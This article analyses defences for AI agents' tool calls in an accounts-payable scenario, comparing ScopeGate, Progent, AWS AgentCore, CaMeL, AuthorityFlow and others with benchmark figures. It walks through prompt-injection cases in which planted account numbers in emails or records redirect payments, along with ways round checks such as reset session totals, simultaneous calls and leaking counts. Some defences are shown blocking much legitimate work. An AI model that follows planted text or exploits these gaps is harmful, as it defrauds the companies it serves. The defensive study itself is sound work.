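ScopeGate made no errors in its three main tests. The first used 48 prepared calls with tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters and values of the wrong type. In the second, a language model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed ones and two legitimate ones. The third test used ten legitimate calls.

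If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are random, the chance of seeing no error in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least five per cent of the time is therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Test | Errors | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| prepared bypass attempts | 0 of 48 | about 6% |
| attempts by an adapting attacker | 0 of 29 | about 10% |
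| legitimate calls refused | 0 of 10 | about 26% |

The last bound would bother an accounts department most. A control that wrongly refused every fourth payment could still have passed that test.

The trials weren't random, either. One person wrote the 48 calls, and a single model produced the 29 attempts. ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same conditions, so the risk comes from kinds of calls that nobody thought to test rather than from chance. "Not a number" was one example until someone tried it. The code is public, so others can look for more.

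### Progent's rules

A single ceiling for all invoices still allows large errors on individual invoices. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy language that can be much more specific. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its parameters, such as a maximum, a list of values or a text pattern. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

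For the request to pay invoice 4417, the policy might look like this in a simplified notation:

```
# before the first call
allow   get_invoice      when invoice == 4417
allow   get_vendor
allow   create_payment   when invoice == 4417 and amount <= 10000
forbid  update_vendor_bank, and ask the user

# after get_invoice has returned
allow   get_invoice      when invoice == 4417
allow   get_vendor       when vendor == 208
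allow   create_payment   when invoice == 4417 and vendor == 208
                              and amount == 1840
forbid  update_vendor_bank, and ask the user
```

The agent couldn't call `update_vendor_bank` even without the last rule. The rule makes Progent ask the user instead of returning an error to the agent. It can also end the agent's work.

A second language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker might therefore plant text that persuades this model to grant more permissions. Progent guards against this with a solver, a program that can prove whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. The solver checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one would refuse. If there is no such call, the new policy is no broader than the old one, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, the change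 needs approval. For example, approval would be needed if a remark on the invoice persuaded the model to add `update_vendor_bank` to the policy.

The solver can't check whether the number in a narrower policy is correct. If a false entry in the invoice lists the amount as 8,140, the model may propose *amount == 8140*. That is narrower than *amount <= 10000*, so Progent adopts it and permits the wrong payment. This helps explain why Progent did so little against manipulated parameters in the AgentPI test by Wang and colleagues. Preventing such payments requires checking where the value came from.

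Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| no defence | 39.9% |
| first policy only, without later changes | 2.5% |
| changes allowed, and every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before reading any outside text. Only six per cent of the later changes expanded the policy, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. The last row assumes an alert reviewer who never permits payments to arbitrary recipients or adds an attacker's address to a list.

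Agents completed their ordinary tasks about as well with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, the Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The AgentDojo tests left out two attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because limits on tool calls can't address them.

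*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) adds a check on the order of calls. Its audit compares each call with a graph of the task's steps. If the graph puts `get_vendor` before `create_payment`, for example, the audit would block `create_payment` until `get_vendor` had finished. It also blocks calls to the wrong tool. If only the parameter values are out of scope, it flags the call instead.

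When a control refuses a call, it also has to give the agent some answer. Progent explains the reason and suggests trying other tools or values, which helps an agent that has made an honest mistake but may also help one that is looking for a way around the limit. ScopeGate's attacker received such explanations for 40 rounds without success, which suggests that a strict list can remain effective after some disclosure, though a loose rule may not.

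### Amazon's policy engine

AWS sells per-call checks as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against the company's policies. AWS says that once a company attaches a set of policies to the gateway, the gateway blocks everything they don't permit.

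The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only up to 500 dollars. The rule takes John's name from his verified login and the amount from the tool call. The example's description sets the limit at 500 dollars or less, but the rule permits only amounts under 500. The gateway enforces the rule as written, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars.

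The accounts department could write a similar rule that lets its staff make payments of up to 10,000 euros. But an ordinary AgentCore policy couldn't require the amount to match invoice 4417. The only details of a call it can read are the tool's input parameters, and the invoice's amount is in an earlier tool's output.

### Who should write the rules?

Rules that administrators write in advance are as broad as other fixed permissions, but text in an invoice cannot influence them. A model can write much narrower rules for each request with almost no effort from the company.

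Those tighter rules work only if the user's request is honest. Shi and colleagues assume it is, since their model treats the request as the source of authority. If a customer asks Tenable's travel agent to set the price of a trip to zero, a policy that follows this request will allow it. Model-written rules can therefore limit escalation beyond the task, but an administrator has to set the limits that stop users from exceeding their own rights.

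Progent can combine an administrator's generic policy with a task policy. It applies the generic policy first, and the task policy can't permit anything the generic one forbids. A broad generic permission is risky, though, because Progent follows it without checking the task policy. If an administrator allows `get_vendor` in general, the task rule that limits it to vendor 208 has no effect.

In the system described in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026), the person responsible for the data writes an owner policy that sets the most any agent may do. Whoever builds an agent can add a policy that narrows this. The narrower of the two always applies, so a permission in the owner policy never cancels a restriction on one agent. The owner can still allow too much, and the researchers acknowledge that analyzing the rules cannot show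 what the company wanted.

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes Greenlight, a newer AWS service in which a model drafts rules and administrators approve them. AWS offered it as a preview in December 2026. The model works from material the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Software then uses mathematical logic to check for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

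Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output covers policies written in advance, so Greenlight would violate it. His concern is reasonable, because logs may include calls an agent made after someone misled it, and a model could turn those calls into permissions. But the alternative for many companies is a few coarse rules, or none. Administrators will probably end up with better rules by reviewing a draft against real calls than by starting from scratch, provided they don't simply accept whatever the model suggests.

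### Where the check sits

A policy only applies to calls that reach the policy enforcement point. The main places to put this point are the agent framework, a gateway in front of the tools, and the target API, such as the ERP system's.

| Place | What it can take into account | How a call can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | the user's request, the plan and earlier steps | a developer leaves the check out, or the agent runs a command outside the framework |
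| Gateway | the tool, its parameters and, if the host passes it on, the user's identity | the agent uses a built-in tool, or finds a credential that works directly at the API |
| Target API | the credential, the record and its current state | only through another entrance to the same data, such as a direct database login |

Surapani and colleagues find the same trade-off across six possible placements for a check. Moving a check away from the model and closer to the data makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information about the task. They recommend layering several checks.

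A developer can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code, and it then covers the agent's built-in tools as well as its MCP servers. A user can instead run Progent as a proxy in front of the MCP servers, without changing the agent. The proxy misses built-in tools that don't use MCP, which may include the most powerful ones, such as a command line.

AWS's gateway has a similar limit, since it enforces policies only on traffic that passes through it. A gateway would have missed the deletion request that PocketOS's coding agent sent straight to Railway. A company that relies on a gateway therefore has to keep the ERP credential behind the gateway, where the agent can't read it, and block other network routes to the ERP system. Greenlight blocks agents from reaching any network destination that administrators haven't approved.

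An agent can't easily avoid checks made by the target API itself. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which the employee's identity travels with each request. In AWS's example, sales and finance staff share one agent for customer information. When a sales employee asks a question, the database returns only the sales department's records, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules for that person. A planted instruction can't change either restriction. Document searches in this design rely on a weaker filter in the application, so AWS recommends separate document stores where a company needs stricter isolation.

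Like other checks of the user's rights, this design can't catch a wrong amount that the clerk is allowed to pay.

Millstone and colleagues tested gateway software that checks each call before it reaches the service and each answer before it reaches the model. It can refuse a call, reduce the number of records a query returns, or remove fields from the answer. They ran 71 tasks with four models on simulated versions of ServiceNow and the work-tracking program Jira. Every agent in the main comparison had six written rules about handling data, and some also had the gateway check.

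| Result | Written rules only | Written rules and gateway check |
|---|---|---|
| protected data reached the model or the answer, or a forbidden change went through | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| the agent completed the requested task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| the agent did the permitted work without any such failure or disclosure | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules cut the share of answers containing exact protected values from 27.5 per cent to 3.7 per cent. However, protected data still reached the model in 52.1 per cent of cases, compared with 55.1 per cent without the rules. The agents had mostly learned to leave out of their answers the protected data they had already received. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages could not prevent this access either, because it acted only after the tools had run.

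The large drop in completed tasks may not be typical, because the researchers chose tasks in which a policy should intervene. Of the 71 tasks, 12 asked for something the policy was meant to refuse or hold for approval. Only five should have passed unchanged. The agents completed these 90 per cent of the time with the check in place, but five tasks are too few to show how often it would obstruct ordinary work. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which uses a fuller version of the software in production.

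A large company may have to maintain such checks in many places. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) quotes Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, who expects companies to have agents in several clouds and business applications, each with its own controls. She doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them together. If one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agents' software and the security, she advises customers to test independently whether the controls work.

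### Twenty payments under the ceiling

A ceiling of 10,000 euros per payment does not limit the total. An agent can move 200,000 euros in twenty payments of 10,000, and every call will pass the check. This can happen without an attacker if the agent misunderstands which invoices are due.

Cedar can't prevent this because it evaluates one request at a time and gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before (InfoQ, 2026). This makes policies easier to audit and analyse mathematically, but it also means Cedar can't keep a running total.

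A cumulative limit compares the total with the new payment included. If *s* is the sum of earlier payments in a period, *a* is the new amount and *L* is the limit, the call may run only if

*s* + *a* ≤ *L*

A limit of 25,000 euros a day allows two payments of 10,000 and blocks a third. It still permits 500,000 euros over twenty working days, so the department would probably want a monthly limit as well, and perhaps one for each vendor.

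Dogwood, a language from AWS, extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's history. A rule can count earlier events or add up their values within a period. It can also require one event to happen before another, such as an approval before a payment.

AgentCore keeps the history separately for each session, and the company's own software has to create the session identifier and send it with every call. If the department follows the advice to start a new agent for each invoice, and its host also starts a new session each time, every session contains one payment and the total never approaches the limit. To prevent this, the department would have to use one session for all payments in the period, if a session can last that long, or keep the total in the ERP system, where the limit would also include payments from other agents. The model must not be able to choose the session identifier, because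 a new one would reset the session total.

Simultaneous calls can also break a limit. If the department has already paid 18,000 euros and two agents each propose a payment of 5,000, both checks may read the same total before either payment is recorded. Each check calculates 23,000 and allows its call, so the day's total reaches 28,000. Millstone and colleagues therefore require such decisions to be made one at a time, using a reliable record. Their released software doesn't run cumulative limits, so their results don't measure how well these limits work. Surapani and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems.

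Repeated requests need separate protection. Suppose that the ERP system records a payment of 1,840 euros, but the connection fails before the agent receives the answer. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it tries again. Both payments together are far below the daily limit. If the host derives the idempotency key from invoice 4417, the payment service can recognize the second request and return the first result. A key that the host generates afresh for every call wouldn't help, because the second request would look like a new payment. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, so the payment service has to remember which ones it has already seen. (The key doesn't help against twenty payments for twenty different invoices, which is why a department needs both controls.)

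Individually harmless calls can also add up to harm when an agent only reads data. In one test by Millstone and colleagues, the gateway check hid an email field from the agent but let it search by that field. The agent searched for fragments of an address and reported how many records matched each. A partner's domain matched two records, then each of two names matched one. The agent never saw an address, and every search was within the rules. The researchers suggest a system could limit the number of such searches or withhold exact counts, but they tested neither.

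## How can a check tell whether a parameter value came from a trusted source?

Suppose the accounts-payable department adds a tool, `send_transfer`, for payments that have no invoice. It takes a bank account, an amount and a payment reference. Vendor 208 emails to ask for 640 euros in freight costs. A clerk tells the agent to reimburse the 640 euros, using the bank account on file and the reference from the email. But an attacker who controls the vendor's mailbox has put a different account number in the same email, and the agent calls `send_transfer` with the attacker's account, 640 euros and the correct reference.

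The clerk and the agent are both allowed to make transfers, the amount is far below the ceiling, and the account number has valid check digits. A list of known accounts would stop this transfer, but the department also pays people who aren't on any list, and it wouldn't catch a mix-up between vendor 208's account and vendor 311's. The problem is that the account number came from the email instead of the vendor record.

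*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, describes the provenance of parameters as especially important because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its parameters derive from untrusted values. A tool call doesn't record where its parameter values came from, and any text the model has read may have influenced them. Software therefore has to track each value from the moment a tool returns it.

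### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) tracks values in this way. It builds on Willison's (2023) design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which divides an assistant's work between two language models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits CaMeL to Google DeepMind and welcomes it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

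For the reimbursement, CaMeL would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the result of each tool in a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable but can't read the email inside it.
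3. When the plan needs a detail from free text, the interpreter hands the text to a quarantined model, which returns the detail in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks the labels on the parameters. It can let the call run, block it or ask the user.

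In simplified notation, the plan might be:

```
email     = get_latest_email(vendor=208)
reference = ask_quarantined_model(email, "payment reference")
vendor    = get_vendor(208)
send_transfer(vendor.bank_account, 640, reference)
```

When the interpreter reaches the last line, the three parameters have different labels:

| Parameter | Where the value came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| bank account | the vendor record | vendor record |
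| amount | the clerk's request | user |
| reference | the email, through the quarantined model | email |

The attacker's account number never reaches `send_transfer`, because the plan takes the account from the vendor record. The email may still mislead the quarantined model, but TechSpot points out that this model has no tools or memory, so it can't act. The worst it can do here is return a wrong reference. The reference keeps its "email" label after the model extracts it, because extracting a value doesn't make it more trustworthy.

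The labels matter more when the plan needs a sensitive value from untrusted text. If the clerk had asked the agent to pay into the account given in the email, the privileged model would have written a plan to do so. A policy requiring bank accounts to come from the vendor record would then block the transfer. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes the two models as protecting the order of the calls and the labels as protecting the data that moves between calls.

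In a smart-home demonstration by Ji and colleagues, CaMeL followed the right plan but granted door access to an attacker's identification number. They describe the fixed plan but mention no policy on where the number may come from. A policy that refused numbers from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the owner's real request, because the owner had asked the agent to take the daughter's number from a message.

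### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) examine CaMeL from the viewpoint of their employer, SentinelAI. They write that CaMeL by default rejects any tool call whose parameters depend, even indirectly, on untrusted data. That rule would block the reimbursement because of its reference, even though the account and amount are correct. Tallam and Miller blame many of CaMeL's failed tasks on its treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

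A company can write a more permissive policy, for example one that allows an email to supply the reference but not the bank account. However, each tool has its own policy function, and Tallam and Miller expect organizations with hundreds of APIs to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They also note that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types. If a clerk copies a paragraph from a phishing email into the request, the privileged model treats it as part of the clerk's instructions.

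CaMeL is slow as well. According to Tallam and Miller, its second model roughly doubles the number of model calls. *ToolFence* tested 200 cases with Qwen3-max and found that an undefended agent took 6.3 seconds on average, while CaMeL took 81.7 seconds because CaMeL generates and runs code in several rounds.

Information can also leak without appearing in a parameter. Suppose a plan requests a web page once for each unpaid invoice. Every request may contain only harmless values, but anyone who can count the requests learns how many invoices the company hasn't paid. Tallam and Miller list error messages and execution time as similar leaks. They suggest limiting the number of repetitions when it depends on confidential data.

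A label can get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes agents that each run their own copy of CaMeL. The first agent could include an account number from an email in a written instruction to a second agent, whose privileged model would treat the whole instruction as trusted. The paper's version, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

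Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also warn that developers easily make mistakes at such boundaries and that deliberate exceptions are hard to audit. They built a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every step of a computation passes the labels on. The machine-checked security proofs for its interpreter cover how the labels move, but they can't establish that the company was right to trust the vendor record.

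### Three other ways to use provenance

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, replace each untrusted value with an identifier, so the main agent sees something like `#DATA1` instead of an email's text. It can pass this identifier to a tool, or ask a second agent with few permissions to extract a detail, which comes back as another identifier. The main agent can still read trusted results and plan its next step from them, so it doesn't have to write the whole plan in advance.

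Prompt Flow Integrity asks the user for approval before an untrusted value enters a sensitive call, and shows the value and its source. It does the same before the agent follows instructions from an outside document. In tests with four models from 2024, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on a set of operating-system tasks. But Kim and colleagues counted every alert as a stopped attack, so the result depends on users refusing the bad calls. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the user would have seen 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks before every call. The design also depends on tools that work correctly and on proper classification of their results. The researchers wrote the classifications for the tests by hand.

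SEAgent, the defence by Ji and colleagues, labels whole tools, agents and databases instead of individual values. A label records, for example, whether a tool returns unverified text from outside the company, whether it can change anything, and how sensitive the change is. One rule blocks a tool that makes moderately or highly sensitive changes if the agent has read such text.

With these rules, SEAgent had an attack success rate of 0 per cent on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injection tests. Without a defence, the rate on AgentDojo was 39.14 per cent. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted source, and the tests used labels that a model had proposed and people had corrected. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule covers, so a harmful call can go through if someone forgets to write a rule for it.

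The rule on outside text would have protected the department's 640 euros, but it would also have blocked the transfer to the correct account, because the agent had read the email either way. Ji and colleagues tested how well SEAgent handles ordinary work on a different benchmark, API-Bank. It completed tasks about as well as an undefended agent and raised only two false alarms, both after the agent had read Wikipedia. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the alarms but also the protection against a false entry. They don't report how well SEAgent handles ordinary work on AgentDojo, so their zero there doesn't show how much legitimate work the rules would prevent.

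*ToolFence* fixes the permitted source of each sensitive parameter in advance. A model that sees only the request and a reviewed list of tools writes the rules, and ordinary software enforces them. For the reimbursement, the rules could be:

| Parameter of `send_transfer` | Permitted value |
|---|---|
| bank account | the account that `get_vendor` returned for vendor 208 |
| amount | 640, as the clerk typed it |
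| reference | a value from the email the clerk mentioned |

The permission also covers only one transfer, so the agent can't repeat it. If the agent needs a tool that the rules left out, a separate model can approve an extension. *ToolFence* therefore depends on an honest request, a correct list of tools and a reviewing model that doesn't approve too much. In one of its tests, attacks spread over many records persuaded the agent that a harmful step was necessary for the work, and 29.4 per cent of them still succeeded with Qwen3-max.

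On AgentDojo with the same model, *ToolFence* reduced attack success from 21.2 per cent to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent. CaMeL also stopped every attack in this test but completed 43.1 per cent of the ordinary tasks. *ToolFence* took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. In a separate test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the rules on parameters raised attack success from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent.

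To check a value that should come from a tool, the system searches for it in the tool's output. Taken literally, this rule would reject a value that is half of a dinner bill, because the agent calculated that number and it doesn't appear in the output. The check could also accept the wrong number from an email that contains several.

### AuthorityFlow

An email can be a proper source for a payment reference but not for a bank account. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* bases AuthorityFlow on this distinction. AuthorityFlow specifies what a source may determine for each task, and it checks tool calls in four steps.

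First, AuthorityFlow divides tool results into source spans. A span is a piece of information that has a single origin and that the same people can change. The bank account field in a vendor record is one span, and a free-text note in that record is another, because more people may be able to write it. Each span gets a basic level of trust: high, low or unknown. Nobody can raise a span's level by writing in it that the text is official.

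Second, AuthorityFlow uses the clerk's request and the tool descriptions to decide which span may support which fact. The researchers write this as

*A*(*r*, *f*) = 1

if source *r* may support fact *f* in the current task, and 0 otherwise. For the reimbursement, the relation includes these entries:

| Source span | May determine the bank account? | May determine the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| bank account field in the vendor record | yes (1) | no (0) |
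| text of the email | no (0) | yes (1) |

AuthorityFlow then freezes the relation before it reads the values in the proposed call, so an account number in the call can't change the rules used to check it. If the clerk had explicitly asked the agent to use the account in the email, the first column would be different, and the same email would be allowed to determine the account.

Third, it traces the facts behind each parameter. For the bank account in `send_transfer`, there are two:

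- *f*₁: the payment is for vendor 208
- *f*₂: the number in the call is vendor 208's bank account

AuthorityFlow looks for the evidence behind each fact, *E*, and records which source spans it comes from. It does more than search for a matching number, because that number might appear in the email for an unrelated reason.

Finally, each fact has to pass two tests. The support test, *S*, asks whether the evidence really establishes the fact. The authorization test, *Auth*, asks whether every source span behind the evidence may support that fact under the frozen relation. AuthorityFlow accepts a fact only if

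*V*(*f*) = *S*(*E*, *f*) ∧ *Auth*(*E*, *f*) = 1

where ∧ means "and". It accepts the parameter only if all its facts pass. The clerk's request establishes that the payment is for vendor 208, so *V*(*f*₁) is 1. The result then depends on *f*₂:

| Account in the call | Evidence for *f*₂ | *S* | *Auth* | *V*(*f*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the account on file | the vendor record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the attacker's account | the email | 1 | 0 | 0 |
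| the attacker's account | the vendor record | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the attack, the email lists the attacker's number as vendor 208's account, so the support test passes. The authorization test fails, so the parameter's overall result is 1 ∧ 0 = 0 and AuthorityFlow stops the transfer. Citing the vendor record wouldn't help the attacker, because the record contains a different number.

The researchers removed parts of AuthorityFlow one at a time to see how much each contributed. Attack success was 9.03 per cent with the complete system, 28.47 per cent without the support test and 62.50 per cent without the authorization test. When they replaced the task-specific relation with fixed trust in each source, security hardly changed, but the agent completed only 59.72 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 82.64 per cent. Much of AuthorityFlow's usefulness therefore comes from allowing a source in one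 task and refusing it in another.

### FactAuthBench

The researchers tested AuthorityFlow on FactAuthBench, a benchmark they built by extending AgentDojo. FactAuthBench contains 144 paired cases in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Both halves of a pair have the same user task, but only one contains information from an attacker. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call that runs.

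In the table, utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes with the attacker's information present. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | Qwen3.6-27B: benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | GPT-4o: benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.28 | 3.47 | 93.06 | 81.94 | 27.78 | 57.64 |
| Spotlighting | 92.36 | 25.69 | 69.44 | 84.72 | 30.56 | 59.72 |
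| Melon | 86.81 | 2.78 | 79.17 | 79.17 | 25.00 | 43.06 |
| CaMeL with policies | 43.75 | 29.17 | 0.69 | 39.58 | 26.39 | 2.08 |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64 | 27.08 | 9.03 | 73.61 | 20.83 | 5.56 |
| AuthorityFlow with purification | 84.72 | 58.33 | 9.03 | 75.00 | 60.42 | 5.56 |

With Qwen3.6-27B, most attacks still succeeded against Spotlighting, which marks outside text, and Melon, which reruns the agent with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls. CaMeL let through one of the 144 attacks on that model, and AuthorityFlow let through 13. But without an attacker, the agent completed only 63 of 144 tasks with CaMeL, compared with 119 with AuthorityFlow.

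If a check blocks the transfer, vendor 208 still doesn't get its 640 euros. With Qwen3.6-27B, AuthorityFlow stopped 131 attacks, but the agent completed only 39 of the attacked tasks, compared with 42 with CaMeL. With GPT-4o, the agent completed fewer attacked tasks with AuthorityFlow than with no defence. So AuthorityFlow loses its utility advantage over CaMeL under attack unless the system also repairs the call.

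Purification, an optional addition, tries to do this by using AuthorityFlow's findings to propose a new value, such as the account in the vendor record. AuthorityFlow then checks the revised call before it runs. Purification more than doubled utility under attack for both models without changing attack success. Benign utility also rose slightly, probably because purification repaired a few legitimate calls that AuthorityFlow had blocked by mistake.

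### Is a stronger check worth the lost work?

A department can put rough numbers on the choice between CaMeL and AuthorityFlow. In the Qwen3.6-27B results, CaMeL left 56 more ordinary tasks unfinished for every 144, while AuthorityFlow let through 12 more attacks for every 144. Let *c* be the cost of finishing a task by hand, *q* the share of tasks that contain an attack, and *L* the loss from a successful one. If attacks are rare, the two systems cost about the same when

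56 × *c* = 12 × *q* × *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing a task by hand costs five euros and one task in 10,000 contains an attack. CaMeL would then be the better choice only if a successful attack cost more than about 233,000 euros on average. If one task in 100 contained an attack, that threshold would be about 2,300 euros. CaMeL may well be the better choice for an agent that reads mail from the public and makes large transfers, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

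A company can use stricter checks for some operations than for others. Tallam and Miller suggest a basic provenance check for reading open data and the full set of checks for irreversible operations such as transfers. They support this with evaluations of ordinary access control but don't report testing the approach with CaMeL.

The number of completed tasks also doesn't show how often an agent needs help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that autonomy is a better measure of the benefits of rule-based defences, and describes a planner that aims for both autonomy and completed tasks. This matters in comparisons with Prompt Flow Integrity, which can finish many tasks only because a user answers its questions.

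CaMeL had low utility on FactAuthBench and in the test in *ToolFence*, and *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a check modelled on CaMeL rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. Each of the three works promotes a competing defence, and its researchers chose how to configure CaMeL. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, well above the results in *ToolFence*, although the models and settings differ. A company that writes careful policies for a few tools might lose less work than these tests suggest.

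AuthorityFlow's figures need to be read with more caution because the same researchers built the defence and the benchmark, and the attacks they included are the kind AuthorityFlow is meant to stop. Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen3.6-27B is among the strongest models now available. A stronger model might ignore more of the planted information and write better plans for CaMeL. Kim and colleagues analysed 108 tasks that were lost in the tests of Prompt Flow Integrity. About three quarters failed because the model mishandled the identifiers or the questions to the second agent, and a more capable model could plausibly handle these better.

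AuthorityFlow also relies on a model to interpret the request and judge the evidence. The formula is exact, but its inputs are a model's opinions. When the researchers changed this verifying model while keeping Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, the results changed a great deal:

| Verifying model | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.64% | 9.03% |
| GPT-4o | 75.69% | 15.28% |
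| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.50% | 24.31% |

An attacker could try to write an email that misleads both the agent and the verifying model. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* lists robustness to such attacks as a remaining problem, along with ambiguous requests and incomplete tool descriptions. CaMeL's interpreter compares labels without using a model, so persuasive text can't make it ignore a policy. For large transfers, that is a good reason to prefer CaMeL, even though it completes fewer tasks.

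### When the trusted source gives the wrong value

Suppose the agent puts vendor 311's bank account in the transfer meant for vendor 208. The account number comes from the ERP system's vendor records, so a provenance check, which looks only at the source, accepts it. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested 50 attacks in which the value came from a trusted source but wasn't one the user had requested. A provenance check alone let all 50 through. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares each sensitive value with what the user asked for, and it stopped all 50.

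The same paper also compares IntentFlow with a simpler control, a list of permitted values modelled on Progent. In a replay of 20 attacks based on AgentDojo, IntentFlow blocked all of them but completed only 75 per cent of the legitimate tasks, while the list blocked 19 and didn't prevent any legitimate task. Twenty attacks are too few to rank the two, but a department with a small, stable set of payees may not need much more than a list of permitted values.

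AuthorityFlow's support test should also catch vendor 311's account, because vendor 311's record doesn't establish a fact about vendor 208. But neither this test nor a comparison with the request helps if the user has already adopted the attacker's value. In one *ToolFence* task, the user's request gave an attacker's account as the new landlord's. All five unauthorized calls that got past the complete set of rules came from this task. *ToolFence* calls this an intrinsic limit of checking where a value came from, since the software can't detect that someone deceived the user.

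A check can also trust recorded data too easily. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests a monitor that accepts a payee if it has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the recorded data. After the researchers contaminated that data, the monitor accepted 94 per cent of 403 bank payments it had previously flagged, and 99 per cent of 203 cases involving recipients in office tasks. Requiring the payee to come from a tool's result wouldn't solve the problem, because the planted text had also arrived in a tool's result.

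In the accounts department, the false value may have entered the vendor record months earlier. If the vendor-maintenance agent copied an attacker's account from a forged letter, `get_vendor` now returns that account from a trusted field. CaMeL labels it "vendor record", and AuthorityFlow calculates 1 ∧ 1 = 1. Tallam and Miller propose a separate label for every value taken from an uploaded document, so that a policy can keep the value out of the ERP system until someone grants an exception. To protect later payments, the ERP system would also need to store that label next to the account number, because otherwise the label is lost when the agent saves the record.

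## What should people approve, and what can be traced and undone?

A provenance check accepts a false account number once someone has saved it in a trusted record, but a person who knows that vendor 208 has used the same bank for years might reject it. Several business platforms therefore let a company require a person's approval before the software executes a call the agent proposes.

### Two products that ask first

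In ServiceNow, a developer can choose an execution mode when adding a tool to an agent. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that a tool in supervised mode needs a person's approval before it acts. AppOmni recommends this mode for every tool that can send email or create, read, change or delete records. With supervised mode on in Costello's experiment, the administrator would have seen a request to overwrite a ticket after asking only for a categorization.

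The ServiceNow system property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` can cancel this protection. ServiceNow describes it as a way to run workflows fully autonomously, even if they contain tools that aren't automated. According to AppOmni, when the property is on, an agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. The property is off by default. When it is on, individual tools may still be labeled "supervised", so an administrator has to check both the property and the tools.

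Who approves also matters. A company can give an agent a fixed identity, which ServiceNow calls an AI user, with more rights than the person who started the agent. If that person also approves the agent's calls, they can approve a change they aren't allowed to make themselves. An agent that starts automatically has no user in the conversation. In both cases, the company should send the approval request to someone who has the right to make the change.

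Salesforce added confirmations after researchers misused its agents, first for emails and later for Slack messages. 三村 reports that SalesBleed let an outsider post phishing messages in Slack through Agentforce. Employees are likely to trust a message from their own company's agent. The agent now asks for confirmation before it posts, and the message names the person who initiated it, so a colleague who gets a strange link can ask that person.

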